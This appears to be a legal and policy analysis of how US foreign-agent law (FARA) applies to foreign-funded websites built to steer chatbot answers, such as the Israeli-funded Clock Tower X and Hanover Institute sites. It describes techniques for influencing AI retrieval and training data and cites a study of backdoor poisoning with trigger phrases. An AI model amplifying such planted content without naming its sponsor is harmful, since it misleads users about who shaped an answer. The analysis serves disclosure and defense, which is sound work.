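The model is best understood as a channel to readers. A ministry that pays for such pages wants people to read a certain account when they ask a chatbot a question. Press agents have long worked in much the same way, sending releases to editors while most of the public sees only the article that follows. The words "in any way influence" are broad enough to cover both routes, and so is the law's purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives (1966) described that purpose as helping Americans appraise foreign agents and what they are working for. Readers need that help at least as much with an unexplained sentence in a chatbot's answer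 as with a pamphlet.

The comparison with press agents isn't perfect. An editor is a member of the public, so a press release influences at least one person even if the newspaper never prints the story, while a page that no model uses influences nobody. But the definition depends on what the publisher intends or believes and doesn't require success, so it doesn't matter whether chatbots repeat planted claims 5% of the time or 70%, or whether a developer has already filtered the pages out.

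The argument fails if no person is meant to read the result. A page might exist only to steer a software agent that compares suppliers and places orders by itself, or to test whether a crawler picks it up. Neither page is meant to influence a section of the public.

Intent is harder to prove for these pages than for ordinary propaganda. Somebody who buys television time in Ohio obviously wants to reach people in Ohio, but a web page with a dozen visitors a month could be an archive, an abandoned project or a clumsy attempt to earn advertising money. The government would have to show that the page's publisher expected or wanted chatbots to pass the text on to people in the United States in particular, even though the same models serve users worldwide.

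A contract that names ChatGPT, as Clock Tower X's does, largely settles whether the pages were aimed at chatbots. Without such a contract, investigators would have to rely on the pages themselves. VisionHeight's sites specifically allowed American AI crawlers and repeated the same endorsement hundreds of times, which is good evidence that they were meant for chatbots. The Pravda network's poor design and high volume are weaker evidence because they have other possible explanations.

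In the Federal Register, the Justice Department rejected a purpose test for two of FARA's exemptions, partly because the agent would hold the crucial evidence. The definition of political activities also relies on purpose, which can be hard to prove, and only Congress can change it. The definition's alternative wording, "believes will", helps somewhat, because a publisher who has seen reports of ChatGPT citing its pages to Americans can hardly deny believing that Americans will read them.

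The publicity-agent category avoids most of this difficulty. It covers anyone who engages "directly or indirectly" in publishing or disseminating written "matter of any kind" for a foreign principal. The definition doesn't mention an audience, a purpose or a political subject. A page open to everyone is published even if only crawlers load it. Coverage is less certain for a page shown to crawlers but hidden from people, since it's odd to call such a page published. The words "indirectly" and "dissemination" probably cover it, because the publisher is relying on chatbots to distribute the text.

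The drawback is that the category, read literally, also includes American printers, film distributors and web designers with a foreign client. In 2019 a federal court in Florida read it literally and held that a company had to register for broadcasting a government-owned foreign news agency's radio programs. The following year, a senior official in the department's National Security Division suggested a higher standard for publicity agents. According to Morrison Foerster, the department had historically considered this category only together with political activities.

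The department departed from that practice in one of the opinions it withdrew in 2025. A foreign ambassador planned to invest $200,000 for a 20% stake in an American company, which would use the money to develop feature films. The department found that the company would be a publicity agent and, in Morrison Foerster's account, never discussed whether the films were political. It exempted the company from registering because the work was commercial.

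When the client is a foreign government and the web pages carry a political message, the publicity-agent category makes it unnecessary to decide whether a crawler counts as the public. With a private client, that question can come up again at the exemption stage, because the commercial exemption covers only nonpolitical work.

### Pages published from abroad

An activity listed in FARA requires registration only if it takes place "within the United States". A publisher working in Chicago clearly meets this condition, but for one working in another country it may determine whether registration is required. The Justice Department has interpreted the phrase broadly.

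In a 2017 opinion that Covington cites, the FARA Unit did "not concur" that people could avoid registering by working from outside the United States. In another opinion, it found activity within the United States because a company's online platform was "clearly viewable" there. Covington's *DOJ Releases New FARA Advisory Opinions Affecting Digital Media Platforms* (2023) adds that one opinion could affect technology companies that host content for foreign entities but gives them little practical guidance. Federal courts have not ruled on the Justice Department's reading.

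FARA's text gives the department some support. The labeling duty applies to a "person within the United States", whereas the definition of an agent refers to someone who "engages within the United States in political activities". The first phrase specifies where the person is and the second where the activity takes place, so someone abroad might engage in political activities within the United States.

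Even so, "clearly viewable" is too loose a test, because almost every page on the open web is viewable in the United States. Under it, a Paris agency that builds an English-language site for the French government could have to register with the US Justice Department, even if the site was meant for European readers. A court would probably require more, such as content about American politics, the use of American contractors, or settings that invite American crawlers. Even if the department persuaded a publisher abroad to register, the labeling duty still wouldn't apply, so readers might not learn from the page that it was published for a foreign principal.

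### The exemptions

Many people who meet the test don't have to register because they qualify for an exemption. The January 2025 proposal would change some of these exemptions.

The commercial exemption covers "private and nonpolitical activities" that further a foreign principal's genuine trade or commerce. Morrison Foerster describes a January 2025 opinion in which a foreign company wanted to hire an American to find federal agencies that might buy its products. The department concluded that the American would be an information-service employee and would also represent the company before officials. It still allowed the exemption because the work responded to government spending decisions and did not try to change them.

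Under current regulations, an agent loses this exemption if the work "directly" promotes a foreign government's political interests. The proposed rule would delete "directly", so more kinds of work would disqualify an agent. It would also exempt the promotion of recreational and business travel. For decades the department treated tourism campaigns as political because they bring money and jobs to the foreign country, but it now thinks the link to politics is too remote.

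The travel exemption would apply only if the agent's relationship to the foreign principal is "apparent to the public". A billboard can meet that condition, but a chatbot may draw on a web page that clearly names a tourism board and leave the name out of its answer. The proposal doesn't explain whether the agent would still qualify in that case.

A second exemption, for "other activities not serving predominantly a foreign interest", matters more to companies because it can cover political work. Under the current regulation, someone working for a foreign corporation, even a state-owned one, can try to influence American policy without registering if the work directly furthers the corporation's business. The exemption doesn't apply if a foreign government directs the work or if the work directly promotes that government's interests.

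The proposed rule would replace this with a broader inquiry. It would refuse the exemption in any of four situations:

- The agent intends to benefit a foreign government's or party's political interests.
- A foreign government or party influences the work.
- A foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.
- The client is an entity that a foreign government or party directs or largely finances, and the work promotes that government's or party's interests.

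If none of these applied, the department would weigh the foreign and domestic interests. It would consider, for example, whether the public already knows about the relationship and whether a foreign company gains more than an American one. Companies could qualify, and so could charities and other noncommercial bodies.

The department seems to have started weighing interests this way without waiting for a final rule. In an October 2024 opinion, it refused the exemption to an applicant who wanted to campaign in the United States, on behalf of a foreign nonprofit, about another country's fossil fuel industry. The applicant argued that cleaner energy would benefit the whole world, but the department replied that the work "would only incidentally serve domestic interests". In January 2025, it allowed the exemption for joint ventures that would serve an American company and a foreign one "about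 equally" and encourage manufacturing in the United States.

However, in a May 2025 opinion the department denied the exemption to an employee of a foreign-based intergovernmental organization, partly because the organization was not a corporation. The department's own proposed rule would no longer limit the exemption to corporations. Covington's *DOJ Posts Then Takes Down Seventeen New Advisory Opinions* (2025) also finds some tension between the opinions over how to apply the test. A publisher with a foreign nonprofit as a client can't confidently predict whether the exemption would apply.

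Agents of foreign companies and individuals can register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead of FARA. This exemption does not apply if the agent represents a foreign government or political party, or if one is the "principal beneficiary" of the work. In a 2019 opinion, the Justice Department suggested that an agent could lose the exemption even if a foreign government or party was only one of several main beneficiaries, but the department rejected that position in its 2025 proposal and kept the existing rule.

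An agent must also have done some lobbying to use the Lobbying Disclosure Act exemption, so a firm that only publishes web pages can't qualify. A firm that lobbies Congress for a foreign company and also publishes web pages for it might qualify. Those pages might never appear in a public filing, because the Act was designed to reveal contacts with officials rather than web publishing.

FARA exempts "bona fide religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits" and the fine arts. This exemption would normally cover an American university that uses a grant from Kazakhstan to compile a collection of Kazakh texts, even if developers later train models on the collection. The university would not qualify if it chose the texts to improve Americans' opinion of the Kazakh government, because the regulations exclude political activities from the exemption. The department proposed no change to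 the exemption, noting that it had issued only five opinions on the subject in seven years.

FARA's definition of an agent excludes American news organizations that do genuine journalism. To qualify, an organization must be at least 80% owned by US citizens, have only citizens as officers and directors, and not be owned, directed or financed by a foreign principal. The Justice Department sees no reason to treat online outlets differently from printed ones, and found in a 2023 opinion that an online platform qualified. The exclusion does not cover sites that only look like local newspapers if a foreign principal pays for them. A genuine outlet may still sell advertising, so a foreign government could buy a sponsored article on a site that chatbots already rely on. The outlet would not have to register for selling the space, but an American agency that placed the article for the government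 probably would.

None of the proposed changes is in force. Public comment closed in March 2025, and little happened in public for more than a year. The Department of Justice then announced in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* that it was considering a final rule with "many—but not all" of its proposals. Covington dates the entry to August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general, and notes that the department gave no target date for publication.

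In the announcement, the department also promises to "expand the availability" of the exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use. This seems to conflict with the January 2025 draft, which Covington and Morrison Foerster both expect to make the foreign-interest exemption harder for foreign companies to use. The department will probably have to soften or drop that change. Until it publishes a final rule, the existing regulation still applies, along with advisory opinions that don't always follow it.

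### Applying the test

Case A is the Israeli-funded American firm, and case B is the foreign network with no US agent. In case D, a foreign carmaker hires an American optimization firm to get favorable chatbot answers about its cars.

| Step | Case A: US firm paid by a government | Case B: network run from abroad | Case D: foreign carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign principal | Yes | Yes, if a foreign state or company is behind it | Yes |
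| Agency | Yes, by contract | Likely, but hard to prove from outside | Yes, by contract |
| Listed activity | Political activities and publicity agent | Publicity agent, and political activities if aimed at Americans | Publicity agent and information-service employee |
| Within the United States | Yes | Only on the department's untested reading | Yes |
| Exemption | None that fits | None that fits | Commercial exemption |
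| Result | Must register | Escapes in practice | Need not register |

Case A is straightforward. Clock Tower X has a foreign principal whether that principal is Havas or the State of Israel. The commercial and lobbying exemptions don't cover a firm doing political work for a government, and foreign financing rules out the news exclusion. FARA also exempts agents of a country whose defense the president deems vital to that of the United States. Clock Tower X registered instead of using this exemption, which requires the agent to disclose its identity in each communication and to believe that what it publishes is true.

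Case B doesn't require registration, mainly because the people who run the sites are abroad. Requiring them to register would take an aggressive reading of "within the United States." American AI developers copy the pages and repeat them to the public, which looks like dissemination, but a developer that crawls the web for its own reasons isn't acting at the network's request. If the foreign state runs the sites itself, there may be no outside contractor to register, although the state's employees can count as agents.

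This would change if the network used even one American helper. FARA has no minimum amount of work, so a freelancer in Texas whom the network asks to rewrite headlines could have to register. An American web host is a harder case because it acts at a customer's request and indirectly disseminates the customer's pages, which is close to the literal definition of a publicity agent. Congress probably didn't mean to require web hosts to register, but the department's opinions don't rule it out.

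Case D meets the whole test but qualifies for the commercial exemption if the pages are only about cars. That exemption is for agents who engage "only" in nonpolitical work. If the firm adds even one page arguing that tariffs on imported cars hurt American drivers, it is trying to influence policy and needs a different exemption.

The current foreign-interest exemption would probably cover the tariff page, because lower tariffs directly help the carmaker's business. The exemption would be less likely to apply if the carmaker's government had asked for the page or if the state owned the company. Covington cites a 2018 opinion in which the department decided that helping a foreign state bank become a more suitable partner for American banks directly promoted the foreign government's interests. Under the January 2025 draft, even a firm working for a privately owned carmaker might have to register,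 because the page would mainly benefit a foreign business.

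## What the Israeli-funded websites disclosed, and what chatbots passed on

At least two American firms have registered under FARA for work that includes web pages designed for chatbots to pick up, and both work for Israel. They are Clock Tower X, the firm in case A, and Piro, a New York media production company that distributes the reports of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website. The two firms' filings show who the client is, what it agreed to pay and what the pages contain. They show much less about chatbots, and people who read the pages' content in a chatbot's answer may never see the sponsor's name.

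### What a registrant has to file

An agent has to register within ten days of taking on a foreign principal, and before doing any work for it. Two exhibits to the registration contain most of the detail. Exhibit A identifies the foreign principal and, if it is a government, the agency and officials the agent deals with. Exhibit B contains the contract, or the terms of an unwritten agreement, and a full description of the planned work. Employees who work on the account also file their own short form, unless their job is clerical. A graphic designer at Clock Tower X filed one in July 2026.

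The firm files an update every six months. The *Supplemental Statement* (2026) from Tactic COC, a registrant in Miami, shows the standard form. It begins with any changes to the registrant's name, ownership and branch offices, and later covers its activities, income and spending.

The remaining duties concern the informational materials. An agent must file copies with the Justice Department within 48 hours of first sending them out. It must also include a "conspicuous statement" that it is distributing them for the foreign principal and that the department has more information. Allyvia's *A Strategic Power Move* (2026), an article about nuclear power on one of Clock Tower X's sites, has a label at the foot of the page saying that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel.

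The filing duty covers print and anything "reasonably adapted" to circulation among two or more persons, which includes a public web page.

### Clock Tower X's contracts and the $46.5 million

Clock Tower X's 2025 contract was fairly open about chatbots. It called for the firm to create websites to "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations" and to use software called MarketBrew AI to raise the search ranking of "relevant narratives". Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reported these terms that September. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, is a think tank that favors less US military involvement abroad.

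Most of the contract concerned human audiences. At least 80% of the content had to suit Gen Z viewers on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and the campaign had to generate at least 50 million impressions a month. Clock Tower X would also place its messages with Salem Media Network, a conservative Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive.

Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) explains what the vague phrase "GPT framing results" meant in practice. Market Brew, which Parscale's firm invests in, built a simulated AI platform and tested which pages it drew on. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organization did best. The team had created nine websites to match what chatbots were likely to pick up.

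The paperwork that Clock Tower X filed in June 2026 contains none of this. Where Exhibit B calls for a full description of the firm's activities, the firm wrote "Activities consistent with the registration". Under political activities, it described media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The attached work order, dated June 2, lists "Digital Advertising" at $4.5 million for each month from April to October, although April and May had already passed. Someone who read only this latest contract would have no reason to connect it with chatbots.

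News reports usually value the work at $46.5 million, which is the sum of $15 million that Havas had already paid Clock Tower X and $31.5 million that it had agreed to pay. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), Justice Department records show that Havas paid the $15 million in six installments between October 24, 2025 and March 3, 2026. The $31.5 million is the total of the seven payments in the June work order. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, published in July 2026, calls the full $46.5 million the value of a contract to influence chatbots, but the filings do not support that description.

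The $15 million is harder to match to a contract. The December 2025 update set the price at $9 million, and Axios reported that Israel had paid that amount by late April 2026. Axios also reported that Israel had recently renewed the contract, so an extension early that year may account for the other $6 million.

The total also doesn't measure what Israel spent on influencing chatbots, because it includes videos, advertising and, according to Axios, a text messaging campaign. The latest work order puts everything under "Digital Advertising", so it doesn't show how much went into the websites.

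When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the sites, he replied that the outlet hadn't "uncovered" anything, because they were "explicitly disclosed in our FARA filings". He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said his team was correcting false claims by Iran.

He is largely right about disclosure. Clock Tower X named Israel, filed its pages and labeled its sites, and journalists learned about the chatbot work from a contract the firm itself had submitted. His defense is weaker for the June 2026 paperwork, which gives a less informative description despite a far larger sum.

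### The missing middleman

Havas Media hired both firms but discloses much less than either. According to the Guardian, Havas's American subsidiary used to be a registered agent of Israel and had to itemize what it received. Its filing for the six months before October 31, 2023 shows $2,951,745 from its German sister company. The subsidiary ended its registration on October 31, 2025, a week after the German company first paid Clock Tower X.

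The German company now pays American contractors directly. FARA treats it as a foreign principal, so it doesn't have to file anything. Five American firms have named Havas as the intermediary in their registrations, but each reports only its own part of the campaign, so a reader who wants the total has to add up the payments from all five.

The Guardian searched the procurement records of the Israel Government Advertising Agency, known as LaPam, and found that the agency's last contract with Havas had expired in March 2024. It found no later award that would cover the $24.9 million Havas then paid two of the American firms. Havas did not respond to Responsible Statecraft's questions about the Clock Tower X contract.

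### Piro's storytelling pilot and the Hanover Institute

Piro registered on June 2, 2026. Its filing on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) named Havas Media Germany, on behalf of LaPam, as its foreign principal and listed two Israeli officials. One of the officials, Eran Shayovitch, was also the contact for Clock Tower X's 2025 contract. The filings contain few other clues that the two firms' work is connected.

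Piro's work order for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot" looks like a film budget. It includes $400,000 for directors, crew, actors, cameras, editing and music, and $190,000 for audience research, strategy and scripts. The rest is for creative direction, distribution advice and measuring the results. The order doesn't mention AI, chatbots or a research institute. In Exhibit B, Piro described its work as "strategic communications and media relations services" and wrote that it might include communications "intended to influence the U.S. public".

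The Hanover Institute appeared two months later. By the Guardian's count, it published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words between August 6 and August 14. It published 73 of them in two days. The reports have no named authors, and the Guardian could find no legal entity or physical address for the institute.

The larger work order may not have paid for the Hanover reports. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a second order, worth $100,000 for two months of work. It also quotes paperwork in which Piro described "factual, source-supported informational materials" to educate the American public. That phrase fits the reports much better than anything in the storytelling pilot. If the smaller order paid for the whole site, the reports cost about $800 each.

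Several features suggest that the intended readers were chatbots:

- All but one of the 124 headlines open with a question of the kind that people type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"
- The site had an llms.txt file, which tells AI systems what a site contains and how to read it. At first this was the standard file of Res, a platform that helps companies get chatbots to cite them. The site later replaced it with a file of its own.
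- Hai Tran, who founded Res, registered in July as Piro's subcontractor, with the job title "digital strategist".
- Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization, for which it offers to write content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

The site's format also suits chatbots. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), which Piro filed on August 7, opens with a list of key findings. Many later sections have a question as their heading and begin with a direct answer, and six more questions and answers come before the list of sources.

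The report looks careful, but its first paragraph contains a basic mistake. It says attempts to make six models produce biased content succeeded between 0% and 76% of the time, depending on the model, with an average of 75.7%. The six results it lists later average about 51%. The sentence evidently combines two different measurements, and a chatbot that picked up only that paragraph would repeat the mistake.

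AI probably wrote much of the text. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) describes running 12 reports through GPTZero, a tool that detects AI writing. GPTZero rated 11 as AI-written with high confidence and the other with moderate confidence. Such tools make mistakes, but a site with no named staff that produces 73 long reports in two days is almost certainly using AI.

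The reports don't always repeat official Israeli positions. One rejects the theory, promoted by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, that foreign funding of universities is a good explanation for antisemitic incidents. The slant comes more from what the reports treat as uncertain. For example, the Guardian counted 20 that respond to human rights groups' accusations of genocide or apartheid against Israel by noting that no court has reached a verdict. It also found that 88 reports, including ones on land registration and the blockade of Gaza, cite the same study of antisemitic Facebook comments.

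Piro filed and labeled this material. By September 4, its informational materials filings had numbers up to 60, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and 404 Media reports that Piro uploaded a copy of every article. Sixteen of the files date from August 23, nine days after the last report in the Guardian's count. If they contain reports the Guardian counted, Piro missed the 48-hour deadline, but they may contain newer or revised pages.

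The institute's account of its funding was less reliable. It first claimed to have no external funding, and later added that this "was true when it was written". But Piro had signed its contract with Havas on April 30, more than three months before the first reports appeared. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) also dates the website's launch to early August.

The institute defends leaving out authors' names by saying that the label and the Justice Department's register identify who is responsible. Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, told Politico that the firm was answering misinformation about Israel with "accurate, sourced facts". Piro did not respond to 404 Media. Israel's foreign ministry has said it does not conduct "influence operations" in the United States and complies carefully with American law.

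### What the forms leave out

None of the forms has a question about whether an agent is writing for AI models. Exhibit A covers only the foreign principal. Exhibit B covers the contract, the work and the money. Its examples of political activity include lobbying, public relations and "perception management", and it also mentions speeches, social media and internet postings. The six-monthly statement comes closest, with a checklist of audiences for informational materials, such as legislators, newspapers and libraries. Software isn't on the list, although a firm could add it under "other".

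The forms are only partly to blame for the vague disclosures. Exhibit B requires agents to describe their activities "fully" and to state the means they will use to influence policy. In July 2026, Rosenberg was advertising on LinkedIn that Piro could shape chatbots' answers, so the firm could have disclosed more. The Justice Department could also have sent back an answer as empty as "Activities consistent with the registration".

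A direct question would still help, because agents sign these forms under penalty of perjury and a false "no" is much riskier for them than a vague description. The question would have to cover secondary aims, since both firms could truthfully say that their ultimate aim is to reach people. It could ask whether the agent designs, formats or places any material so that AI systems will retrieve it or learn from it, and if so, on which pages.

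### How a label gets lost

The labels on the Clock Tower X and Hanover sites are at the bottom of each page. On the Hanover report about racial bias, the label comes after the sources, a newsletter sign-up box and the site menu. A chatbot may never receive the label, though a person who scrolls that far can read it.

Companies don't publish all the details of their search tools, but the usual steps are well known. Software downloads a page and removes menus, footers and other repeated text, leaving the article. It divides the article into passages, ranks them against the user's question and gives the model only the best matches. A disclosure label in the footer can be removed along with it. If the label survives, it ends up in a passage at the bottom of the page that rarely matches the user's question, so it rarely reaches the model.

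The page's question-and-answer format makes the label easier to lose, because each short answer makes sense on its own and a chatbot can use one without including the label. Even when the model receives the label, it may not mention it. The user then gets a link and has to open the page and scroll down to learn who paid for it. When Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, raised this with Perplexity, it replied that users could visit the site and judge for themselves. He questioned how many people do that.

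Disclosures can also be lost when articles are copied. FARA requires the agent to label what it distributes, but an unrelated person who copies an article has no such duty and may well leave out the footer. In early 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers and reported in *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* that the tools sometimes cited syndicated or copied versions instead of the originals.

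Labels are even less likely to survive in training data. Developers often delete lines that are repeated across many pages because they add nothing new. A FARA label is identical on every page of a site, so this cleaning can remove it and keep the article.

The Justice Department's copies are sometimes hard for software to read. Clock Tower X's *Strong Allies. Safer America* (2026) has the label in several places, but some of the labels come out as gibberish when software extracts the text from the filed PDF, apparently because the department's receipt stamp overlaps them.

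### What chatbots did with the sites

Drop Site News tested how chatbots handled Clock Tower X's sites. One of its questions was "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia, the Clock Tower X site about the US-Israel alliance, as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the firm's websites.

Drop Site then asked the chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini pointed out that the site was part of an Israeli influence operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

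Two of the five chatbots left out the sponsor even when asked about the site by name, which is when the label should be easiest to find. This is good evidence that labels fail. A user who asks a general question about military cooperation has even less reason to suspect that one of the sources was produced on behalf of a government.

Drop Site's finding is much weaker evidence that the sites changed an answer. Many American officials and commentators favor closer military cooperation with Israel, so Perplexity might have answered yes without Allyvia. The question's wording also favors a yes. To measure an effect, Drop Site would have had to ask the question many times, with and without Clock Tower X's sites in the search results. GDI did this with pro-Russian sites and found little change in Claude's answers.

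Drop Site also examined training data and, according to Responsible Statecraft, concluded that many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, "had been successfully trained on data from those websites". Drop Site writes that disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis thought the campaign was working.

The claim about training is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it directly. The Guardian found that seven Clock Tower X sites appeared 294 times in the July 2026 index of Common Crawl. Each release has about two billion items, so that is roughly one in seven million. The count is also weak evidence about Gemini, because DFRLab describes Common Crawl as the backbone of training data mainly for models built outside the leading labs.

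Copilot is also an odd example because it has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so if it had learned from the sites, ChatGPT probably would have too. A difference between the two would more likely come from their search tools.

Drop Site supports its case with an October 2025 study by Anthropic, which found that about 250 malicious documents can create a "backdoor" in a model of any size. In that study, researchers planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish in response to a rare trigger phrase. The study doesn't show that 250 ordinary articles can change a model's answers about Gaza, a subject that a vast amount of other text in its training data covers.

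Other journalists who tried to get chatbots to cite the sites had mixed results:

| Test | Sites | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, April 2026 | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT | No citations, even with wording from one of the sites |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Clock Tower X | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | No citations |
| Drop Site News, July 2026 | Clock Tower X | Perplexity, Copilot | Both cited the sites |
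| Politico, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT, Perplexity | Both cited the site on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism |
| The Guardian, August 2026 | Hanover Institute | ChatGPT | Linked to four reports and warned about the institute |

The Politico result comes from a summary by CTech, an Israeli technology news site. The table shows that getting a citation is possible but far from guaranteed. It doesn't give a success rate, because journalists asked different questions at different times. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its sites, but declined to provide data.

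In the Guardian's test, the reporter asked ChatGPT specifically for new research from the Hanover Institute. ChatGPT warned of "significant controversy over who funds it and why it exists" and linked to the Quincy Institute's reporting as well as to the Hanover reports. But someone who asked about Gaza and got a single Hanover citation might not have seen the warning.

The warning relied on news coverage of the institute. Piro filed its papers, journalists found them and wrote about the site, and ChatGPT then retrieved their articles. FARA therefore helped inform some chatbot users, but only after the campaign had become news. Few of FARA's roughly 550 registrants get such coverage, and it can't reach people who asked a chatbot before the articles appeared.

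### Labels that software can read

The Justice Department can improve labels without a new law, because FARA lets the attorney general define by rule what counts as a "conspicuous statement". The department's January 2025 proposal would update the labeling regulation for newer media, including social media and online video, and define "informational materials", a term FARA leaves undefined. These changes would help people who watch a video or read a post, but they don't address software that takes a few sentences from a page and leaves out the footer containing the label.

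A simple improvement would be to require the label at the top of an article, beside the headline. More search tools would then treat it as part of the text, and human readers would see it sooner. Search tools could still separate the label from a passage further down the page that answers a user's question.

A machine-readable label would put the disclosure in the page's code in a fixed format, as web pages already do with their title and publication date for search engines. It would need the agent's name and registration number, the foreign principal and its country, and a link to the filing. The department should require this in addition to the visible label, because a disclosure that readers can't see isn't conspicuous. Adding it would take very little work for a publisher like the Hanover Institute, which has already written an llms.txt file for AI systems.

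Search tools would then have to attach the label to every passage they take from the page. They would also need a way to verify the label, because anyone could falsely label an embarrassing site to make it look like the work of a foreign government.

The obvious solution is for the Justice Department to publish a list of registered web domains. Its register shows each filing's date, registrant, document type and foreign principal, with a link to a PDF. As of August 2, 2026, the department's list numbered Clock Tower X's files of informational materials up to 170. To find the addresses of the firm's sites, an AI developer would have to open these files one at a time or rely on press reports, whose counts of the sites range from seven to 11. A domain list would also let software recognize a site that was missing its label, but not copies of its content on other domains.

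None of this helps unless developers use the information, and FARA does not require them to. Voluntary standards have a poor record here. The Columbia Journalism Review found that several chatbots seemed to bypass publishers' instructions to crawlers. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that publishers, AI companies and open-web advocates were still arguing over new technical standards for automated access. Whether to keep or discard a label is the kind of unseen decision by AI companies that DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, regards as reshaping what information people get.

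Showing disclosure labels to users may require more than one company to cooperate. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on outside infrastructure to search the web. If the supplier of that infrastructure strips out the labels, Claude can't show them. Anthropic also said it reviews cases in which low-quality sources reach users and tries to make such cases less common, which suggests another way a developer might respond to a label.

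Requiring chatbots to name the sponsor whenever they rely on a labeled page would be better than excluding every labeled page. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini did this when Drop Site asked about Paxpoint, so it's technically feasible, at least when the question is about the site itself. Exclusion would be easier for developers, but it would penalize firms that register and leave unregistered networks such as Pravda untouched. A publisher might then decide that complying isn't worth it.

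Labels would be less useful for answers that come from training data. Before training, a developer could use them to exclude or limit registered agents' pages. But once a model has been trained on thousands of documents about a subject, it usually can't identify which of them shaped a particular sentence, so it couldn't show the right label.

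## Whether the law covers direct approaches to AI developers

Instead of planting web pages, a foreign government that dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask the company that trains the model for a different one, either directly or through a representative. This is case C. Such an approach is a developer contact, which means a communication to an AI company or its staff that is meant to change how its model behaves. Which US law applies, and whether the public finds out, depends mostly on who makes the contact.

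| Who makes the approach | US law that applies | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomat or ministry official acting openly | None | Nothing, unless one side announces it |
| Hired US firm | FARA, probably | The client, the contract, the fees and some record of contacts |
| State that is a customer or investor | Usually none | What the company or the press reveals |
| Supplier of data | FARA, if an American agent supplies it for a foreign government | The agent's filings |
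| Employee secretly working for a foreign government | Section 951 | Usually nothing before an indictment |

### Why the lobbying law doesn't apply

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) covers only the lobbying of federal officials, so it does not cover a paid advocate's meeting with an AI developer, even though the advocate, like a lobbyist, is trying to persuade someone with power over a decision. The U.S. Senate's *Definitions* defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a covered official of the executive or legislative branch. Covered officials include the president, members of Congress, congressional staff, senior military officers and policy-making appointees. The communication must also concern federal business, such as a bill, a regulation, a contract or a nomination.

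An engineer at OpenAI is not a covered official, so a firm could spend a year pressing her to change what ChatGPT tells people about a border dispute without making a lobbying contact. Meetings with her might count as "lobbying activities" if the firm held them to prepare for a later meeting with a senator, because the Act includes background work for lobbying contacts. Even then, the firm would report its lobbying in general terms and wouldn't have to list the meetings with the engineer.

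The public record therefore covers only the companies' efforts to influence the government. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) used LDA filings to show that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for both. No comparable filing shows what anyone spent lobbying Anthropic or OpenAI.

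Adding AI companies to the list of covered officials would still not make the Act cover foreign governments that contact those companies directly. The Act exempts communications by a "public official" acting in an official capacity, and it defines that term to include any national, regional or local unit of a foreign government.

### Officials who contact a company openly

FARA requires agents to register, and a government that approaches an AI developer itself usually has no agent. Embassy staff act at their government's request, but the law exempts accredited diplomats while they do work that the State Department recognizes as part of their job. It also exempts other foreign officials whose names and duties are on record with the State Department, unless they are publicists or US citizens.

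Section 951, the criminal statute titled *Agents of foreign governments*, has similar exceptions for diplomats and for any "officially and publicly acknowledged and sponsored" official or representative. A ministry's delegation that visits a developer under its own name does not have to use a registered agent or notify the Attorney General. An official who poses as a private researcher has a much weaker claim to the exception.

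These exemptions make sense for a law meant to expose hidden sponsors, because a developer that gets a letter from an embassy knows who sent it. However, the people who use the developer's chatbot don't know that the embassy wrote to the developer.

Direct dealings between foreign governments and American technology companies are routine. In November 2025, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority signed seven agreements with US companies during an investment forum in Washington, according to Arab News' *SDAIA signs seven major US technology partnerships* (2025). The agreements became public because the Saudi state news agency announced them. They concern Saudi Arabia's AI capabilities, and the article doesn't mention any request to change a model's answers.

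Some governments have publicly objected to a chatbot's answers. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described policies of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, wrote on X that the answer violated Indian law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics and current events. The ministry then told large platforms to get permission before releasing undertested AI models. Startups and investors criticized the requirement, and the ministry dropped it within weeks.

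In July 2025, a court in Ankara, Turkey, ordered a block on some content from xAI's chatbot Grok after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. xAI was already deleting offensive Grok posts that week, including antisemitic ones, and said it had acted to stop hate speech.

Both governments wanted their objections known, so these disputes became public without a disclosure law. But an ambassador who privately raises the same complaint with a company that wants to do business in the country may never have to explain it to anyone else.

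### When a government hires an American firm

FARA is most likely to apply when a foreign government pays an American firm to approach an AI developer. The firm acts at the request of a foreign principal and works in the United States, so the main question is whether a private meeting with a company is one of the activities FARA lists.

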